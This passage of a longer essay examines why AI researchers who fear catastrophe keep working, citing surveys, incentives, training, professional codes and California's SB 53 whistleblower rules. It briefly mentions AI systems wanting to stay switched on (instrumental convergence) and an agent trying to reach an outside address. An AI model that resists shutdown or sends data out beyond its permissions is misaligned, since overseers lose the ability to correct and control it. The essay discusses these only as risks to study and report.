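That calculation depends on whether managers act on her reports. If they never do, she achieves nothing by staying, however alarmed she is. It also depends on her job. Coxon's pretraining work made models more capable, so he would have to weigh the harm of speeding up research against whatever he noticed and reported. The argument for staying is much stronger for someone like Hubinger, who works on alignment full-time, although alignment work can also make a model easier to sell.

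The hardest premise to defend is that a researcher who stays to prevent a disaster will recognise when to leave. Bengio has said that he didn't recognise the danger for years. She may accept one compromise after another, because each is small and leaving would mean giving up the influence she gained from the earlier ones. She could protect herself by writing down in advance what would make her resign, and showing it to somebody outside the company.

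If everyone who was worried left, the remaining staff would be those who see the least danger, and the extended race model suggests that a laboratory would then cut more corners. Bengio's advice would therefore work best if enough people followed it to delay the research, and might do harm if only the most careful few did. But staying silently also has little value, because it gives up the power that comes from threatening to leave. Amodei says that when new recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, the rivals become much more interested in that practice. By the same logic, staff could tell Anthropic what it would have to do to keep them.

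Benton's move to METR avoids part of the dilemma. Embedded evaluators can see what goes on inside a company without building its models or depending on it for promotion. There are few such jobs, and an evaluator has less influence over the design of an experiment than the person running it. Embedded evaluation may still be the best choice for many safety researchers, particularly now that Anthropic has let evaluators in.

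### Why people who fear the work continue

Benton's colleagues at least hope to make things safer. Bengio quotes Coxon, who described a more resigned attitude to *Time* magazine: people accept that the race is happening and focus on making their own work as safe as they can, even if they think everything may spiral out of control. Others are hopeful. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Someone can think a technology has a 10% chance of killing everybody and still believe building it carefully is better than leaving it to others.

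Rivalry makes that belief easier to hold. Coxon described to Axios what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify continuing. Many also prefer a joint slowdown to stopping alone, as *Pacing the Frontier* says and as the race models would lead us to expect. Excellent pay, fascinating problems and colleagues in the same position may also keep researchers working. Few people would admit to themselves that these were their real reasons, so they could give the other reasons sincerely and still be wrong about why they continue.

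Researchers can keep building AI and still be right that it is dangerous, just as plenty of doctors have smoked while giving correct advice about smoking. The danger depends on the systems, not on whether Hubinger resigns. Critics sometimes conclude that the warnings can't be genuine, because they believe nobody would keep building something they thought might kill their children.

His conduct is weak evidence of whether he means what he says. Suppose a researcher's warning is equally likely to be sincere or a sales pitch, and that everyone who is pitching stays in the job, as do 80% of those who are sincere, for the reasons above. Learning that a researcher has stayed should then lower our confidence in the warning's sincerity only from 50% to 44%. Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence, because somebody selling Anthropic's products would be unlikely to quit two months before his shares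 vested. Benton points out that Hubinger has also worked on the problem for almost a decade, since long before language models made anybody rich.

The critics are right about a narrower point, that people who stay can't expect outsiders to trust them because they are alarmed. When a chief executive says that his industry may cause a catastrophe and that his own company should go on leading it, the danger may be real, but his claim about his company may still be self-serving. Such a warning is a reason for independent checks on all the companies, including his.

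## What shapes researchers' attitudes and what can change them

Some researchers think hard about the dangers of their work, while others with the same training consider this someone else's job. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed fifteen researchers in AI and biotechnology to find out why. Most were senior, about half worked on AI, and four-fifths worked in the United States.

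### Fifteen interviews

Nathan and Hyams grouped their interview findings into four themes, one of which they call the "engineering mindset", a curiosity about how things work that leaves little interest in rules. A senior AI researcher found policy "boring and distressing" and wished he could ignore it. Yet many interviewees had detailed ideas about policy, from screening DNA orders to changing what journals publish, and presented themselves as exceptions among indifferent colleagues. People who agree to an interview about catastrophe may really be exceptional, or scientists may care more about policy than they admit to one another.

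On self-government, the interviewees thought that scientists had to help govern their own fields because nobody else understood them well enough. One biologist said the problem was that "we can't get anyone else to govern us", not that scientists wanted to govern themselves. Several mentioned a voluntary consortium of companies that make DNA to order, whose members handle about 80% of orders. A scientist who helped set it up had to overcome objections from people who argued that a company would not be responsible if it sold smallpox to a customer who released it. Hardly any interviewees suggested giving the people at risk a say.

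The interviewees attributed most behaviour to incentives, especially money. Technical work pays better than policy work, so people with technical skills who go to Washington tend to return to California. The interviewees were more satisfied with incentives in universities, where a scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding.

The last theme, "norms and persuasion", covers moral reasons and academic fashion. One biologist promoted reforms by making them benefit everyone involved. He denied trying to convince anybody, but then admitted that something must once have convinced him. A few interviewees said that some technical people keep working on governance partly because of effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use the best evidence to do as much good as they can.

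Nathan and Hyams call the resulting pattern "Collingridge misalignment", after the dilemma that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects. Scientists who could steer a technology at that stage ignore their influence, while the people who worry about it work in neighbouring fields and have little say in it. One specialist in DNA synthesis, where companies screen orders, was "amazed" that people designing new proteins had no similar norms. The protein designers could have adopted such norms, but the specialist could only urge them to.

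The interviews show what attitudes some researchers hold, but not how common those attitudes are. Nathan and Hyams found people partly through their own contacts, spoke to only seven or eight who worked on AI, and interviewed nobody working in China. They submitted the paper in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released.

By 2025, all the frontier company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed reported regular discussions at work about AI that improves itself, and one said that leaders encouraged these discussions. But people can take a danger seriously and still disregard their own influence over it. Scher and colleagues cite Elon Musk, who joined the race to superintelligence because he thought it would happen even without him.

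### Who knows the arguments

Some researchers may be unconcerned because they have never encountered the arguments for concern. Severin Field, who later led those 2025 interviews, examined this possibility in a survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* It went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who responded rated their knowledge of four machine-learning ideas and four AI safety ideas, then their agreement with nine statements.

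Many knew little about safety research. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard the term and knew no more. It refers to the tendency of agents with very different goals to want some of the same things, such as to stay switched on. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisors. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

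Respondents' opinions tended to form two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people could always switch off and thought others overstated the risks. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own and considered catastrophe a proper concern for technical researchers. The table gives average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
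|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

People who knew AI safety ideas were more concerned. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But some of the links were weak. Knowledge of instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the opinion that catastrophic risks are overstated, and so accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

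The safety researchers alone could account for much of that correlation. They knew the terms and strongly rejected the idea that people overstate the risks, so including them would create a correlation even if knowing the terms made no difference to anyone else's views. Judging from the published percentages, there were only about eight of them, and most came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

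### Whether familiarity causes concern

Reading the arguments may make people worry about AI, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them. A job in safety research could also make people both more familiar with the arguments and more worried.

Severin Field tested whether reading changes respondents' opinions by randomly giving each of them one of four short passages. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. Five minutes of reading is also a poor test of how years of study affect opinions.

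A live event had a clearer effect, though on a different kind of audience. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University about his co-written book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Soares and Kestin report the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

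The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. That exaggerates the change, because respondents chose between seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer twice. Those who knew least beforehand moved most. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject.)

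| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who already knew the arguments arrived with estimates no higher than the newcomers', which suggests that the arguments don't usually make people more worried. But newcomers who choose to attend such an event are probably unusually worried, which could hide the arguments' effect.

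The Harvard result shows how much an interested audience's views can change in one evening after about an hour of argument. Some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Only eight of the 89 people were faculty members or academic researchers, so the result is weak evidence about the people who build AI.

In Grace's survey, which is more relevant to researchers, those who had thought a lot about the subject were at most slightly more worried than the rest. Familiarity therefore probably causes some concern among researchers, but less than a comparison of safety specialists with everyone else suggests. A campaign to teach the arguments would mostly affect people who have never heard them, and it would be unwise to expect it to bring the two groups into agreement.

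### Judging a danger without a record

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, but experts on risk ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed the number of deaths each year fairly closely, while other people gave more weight to how dreadful, unfamiliar or potentially catastrophic a danger seemed.

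Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, compares forecasts of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The medians were similar, at 3% for AI experts and 2% for college graduates in general. Mandel points out that both groups could be wrong and that the reason they agree is unknown. One possible reason is that there is no annual death toll for AI extinction, so experts have to rely on arguments and analogies much as other people do.

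Personal experience is a poor guide to rare disasters. A researcher who has run 1,000 experiments without an accident will feel reassured. But even if each experiment carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, the researcher would have about a 90% chance of completing all 1,000 without one.

A vivid event can have the opposite effect. Mandel describes how forecasters on the website Metaculus estimated the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe, if one occurred. Their estimate stayed between 20% and 30% for three years, then ranged from 30% to 50% in the months around and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The equivalent forecast for nuclear war changed much less, despite the war in Ukraine. The forecasters may have been right to change their minds, since ChatGPT was evidence of progress in AI, but being able to try it themselves may also have influenced them.

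Nathan and Hyams suggest that people tend either to dismiss improbable catastrophes or to leave them to "a band of obsessives". They think the engineering mindset makes this worse by giving scientists a respectable reason not to get involved.

### Pay, careers and selection

For a long time, worrying about AGI could damage an academic career. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) describes a popular talk about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety, which mentioned a postdoc who had studied the subject in secret. Eight years later, a participant told Field and colleagues that academics who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion still risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought academics also feared for their funding.

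Frontier companies reward different opinions. Sceptics in the same interviews pointed out that these companies depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. An employee who keeps building AI can therefore call it dangerously powerful without much risk to their career, and may even help the company's image. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes "ever-growing pay packages" at these companies, and the money probably influences some people's judgement. But the evidence is mainly people's opinions of each other, so it can't show how large the influence is.

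A company's culture may also come from who joins it, without anyone changing their mind. Field and colleagues heard that "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier companies. People who think AGI is impossible have little reason to join these companies, and people who are sure it will kill everyone have a strong reason not to. Those who do join will tend to expect AGI soon and to believe they can manage it. If selection matters this much, a company could change its culture faster through hiring than through training.

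Selection doesn't remove all critics from the field. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 46% of practitioners considered AI's present effect on society negative and 51% expected its future effect to be negative, compared with 83% and 77% of the public. These practitioners were much more pessimistic than the respondents to the University College London survey. Some may stay in the field to steer it in a better direction.

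### Rules from outside and motives from within

*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) distinguishes two ways to get researchers to choose safer designs. Extrinsic measures constrain or reward them from outside, through laws, fines or funding, and can affect people who don't care about safety. Intrinsic measures make researchers want to build safe AI, for example through social norms, messengers they respect, or a stigma on harmful work.

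Baum warns that an extrinsic measure can fail if researchers resent it. For example, a ban on burning the American flag might lead more people to burn it in protest. Dog owners, by contrast, mostly obey laws about cleaning up after their dogs because they accept the reason for these laws, even though the police rarely enforce them.

Rewards can also weaken a good motive. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) describes three experiments that the psychologist Edward Deci published in 1971. In one, students who had been paid to solve puzzles spent less of their free time on them once the payments stopped. Fines can do similar damage. In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that more parents collected their children late from Israeli day-care centres after the centres began to fine them for it. The parents apparently now saw lateness as something they could buy, and they didn't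 improve when the fines ended.

If a laboratory paid a bonus for every reported hazard, its engineers might report trivial ones and feel less responsible for the rest. But puzzles and day care are very different from frontier AI, and Deci found that praise did not have the same effect as money. The possible harm to motivation is a reason to explain a rule and involve researchers in writing it, but a poor reason to have no rule, particularly for people who weren't well motivated to begin with.

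### Training, funding, publication and codes

The evidence for training is modest. In 2009 Alison Antes and colleagues combined 26 evaluations of ethics courses for scientists and found only a small overall benefit. Most such courses teach general principles. Teaching engineers to recognise particular warning signs in their own logs might work better, and companies could easily test this by planting such signs in the logs.

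Funders have more power because they can withhold money. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) mentions the Ethics and Society Review, which began at Stanford University. Applicants for certain grants must describe how their research could harm society and what they will do about it, then discuss this with a panel before they receive any money. After the first year, all the researchers surveyed were willing to use the review again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. These results are encouraging, but few researchers took part and they were judging their own conduct.

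The discussion with a panel seems to matter. Leading conferences have also asked authors for a statement on how their work affects society, but *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* cites findings that authors often treated the statement as a formality or left it out. Neither method reaches most frontier research, because private investors fund it and companies don't have to submit it to a conference.

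Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 51 experts for their views on 50 practices for AGI laboratories, and 98% agreed that laboratories should review research internally before publishing it. It is less clear how much such a review achieves when others can do the same work. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Two graduates of Brown University announced a copy that August, and OpenAI released the original in November. The delay gave people some time to study the risks, but it didn't keep the capability from others for long.

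Journals have a similar problem. A Canadian team that had recreated the extinct horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, published its methods in 2018 after other journals had rejected the paper, though not necessarily because of the danger. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees feared that stricter review would reward less careful journals. Review can also withhold information that outsiders need. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) considers openness about safety measures probably beneficial, even where openness about other work is harder to judge. A good review would therefore hold back a dangerous method but allow publication of the safeguard against it.

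Professional codes for AI research differ in how specific they are. Under the first of the Asilomar principles for AI, research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence" (Conn, 2017, *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*). This goal is so broad that it doesn't seem to forbid any particular experiment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes more definite duties for safety researchers, including trying to break their own systems and regularly auditing their uncertainty.

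Even a specific code of ethics may have little effect. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a set of ethical problems. Asking them to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code made no measurable difference to their answers. Doctors have more reason to follow their code, because a medical board can end their careers. AI researchers don't need a licence, and employers would probably resist a licensing requirement.

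A norm may spread more easily if people learn that their colleagues already share it. In 1998 Christine Schroeder and Deborah Prentice reported an experiment with new students at Princeton University, many of whom privately disliked heavy drinking but thought their classmates approved of it. Students who discussed this misunderstanding drank less over the following months than students who discussed only their own choices. If Nathan and Hyams's interviewees were wrong to think themselves exceptional, an anonymous staff survey could correct a similar misunderstanding inside a laboratory. *Pacing the Frontier* may already have done so, because it showed more than 1,100 employees that others shared their view.

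### Protection for people who report a danger

An employee who wants to report a danger may still fear losing their job. The California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that AI experts who warn of risks need protection because the models are opaque and regulators have little oversight of their development. SB 53 imposes reporting duties on companies and also gives staff new rights, which are set out in LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* and in the text of the law at FindLaw.

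Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. Any employee can report a violation of the law, including a company's false statement about its safety framework or its failure to report a critical safety incident.

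Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report, and inform their directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

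The protection has large gaps. It applies to employees with contracts under California law, and generally leaves out contractors and outside evaluators, who often do the testing. An engineer who notices an agent trying to reach an outside address could claim the protection for catastrophic risks only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the danger could reach SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. LawAI worries that such a high threshold will discourage people from coming forward. California's labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is about ten minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, although a successful lawsuit could cost the company far more.

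Whoever receives a whistleblower's report also has to understand it. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, the attorney general's office planned to hire an AI expert, and American insiders might otherwise take their concerns to Europe.

Since SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, the best evidence on whistleblowing comes from corporate fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had been dismissed, had left under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Rewards seem to bring forward people whom legal protection alone would not, but SB 53 offers no rewards. A reward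 would be harder to arrange for AI, because a warning about a possible catastrophe recovers no money to pay it from.

### Objections to relying on attitudes

If safety depends on conscience, researchers with the fewest scruples gain an advantage, because they publish sooner and take the jobs that others refuse. This is a serious problem when safety requires everyone to hold back. If 20 people know a dangerous method and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping it secret, the chance that they all do is only 36%. Raising each person's chance to 99% would increase it to 82%, but one person determined to publish would still make the method public, whatever the other 19 did.

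One warning can be enough even if most researchers keep quiet, so changing attitudes is more useful for getting dangers reported than for getting everyone to abstain. Where a single defector can cause the harm, prevention has to rely more on rules.

Self-regulation also risks capture by the people it is meant to restrain. An AI expert interviewed by Nathan and Hyams compared it to putting "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop". In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, respondents from AGI laboratories agreed with the practices more strongly than academics did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. Perhaps people closest to the work see the need for precautions most clearly. But they may also prefer standards that their employers can already meet, and they can agree with a practice without having to follow it. Outsiders can reduce the risk of capture by helping to write the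 standards and checking compliance, although researchers will still know things outsiders don't.

Another objection is that trying to change attitudes can turn into propaganda. One test is whether the method would work equally well if the claim were false. Evidence and counterarguments do fairly well on this test, since people can use them to reach the opposite conclusion. Stigma and admired messengers, both on Baum's list, do badly because they could promote a mistaken fear as easily as a justified one. They could also make a researcher who doubts the danger keep quiet.

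Even education about AI safety can assume from the start that the concern is justified. Severin Field calls unfamiliarity with safety research a gap in "literacy" and suggests that it explains some of the scepticism. But safety researchers in Field's survey knew somewhat less about machine learning than the others, and a sceptic could just as easily attribute their concern to that. A fair course would teach each group what the other knows, and its organisers would measure whether people's forecasts improved rather than whether their fear increased.

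### What works across borders

Legal protection for researchers often doesn't extend across borders. SB 53 doesn't cover a DeepMind engineer with a British contract or an engineer at DeepSeek. Public funders can set conditions only for the research they pay for. Conferences and journals have a wider reach because Chinese and Western researchers publish in many of the same ones, but they can't influence work that companies keep secret.

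Codes of conduct are the easiest measure to share across borders. In 2021 scientists from Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University, working with an international network of science academies, completed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles for codes of conduct in biology. China promoted them at meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention. The collaboration shows that Chinese and American scientists can agree on professional duties while their governments quarrel. There is little evidence yet that the guidelines have changed laboratory practice.

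Foreigners may also be the wrong people to spread a norm. Field and colleagues heard of scepticism in Germany and Britain, as well as in China, about an intelligence explosion. A warning from an American company that wants to stay ahead is unlikely to persuade a Chinese engineer, but one from a respected Chinese scientist such as Andrew Yao has a better chance. Under the race model, if China is behind, such scientists may have more influence over the outcome than anyone in California.

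A shared norm is not much use if nobody knows whom to tell about a breach. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes, despite a broad international consensus that such experiments were premature. Scientists in China and elsewhere condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years. Several American scientists had known of his plans. Some had advised him not to go ahead, but none raised a public alarm, and one later said he had not known whom to contact.

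AI researchers have the same difficulty today. An international office that accepted confidential reports from any country could give them a place to report their concerns, even if it had no power to enter a laboratory. It would be safest for researchers in countries that tolerate such reports. An engineer in China who described a company's unreleased model to a foreign body might be breaking the law on state secrets, and an American could face prosecution for revealing classified work. Governments would therefore have to agree in advance not to punish people for reporting to the office.
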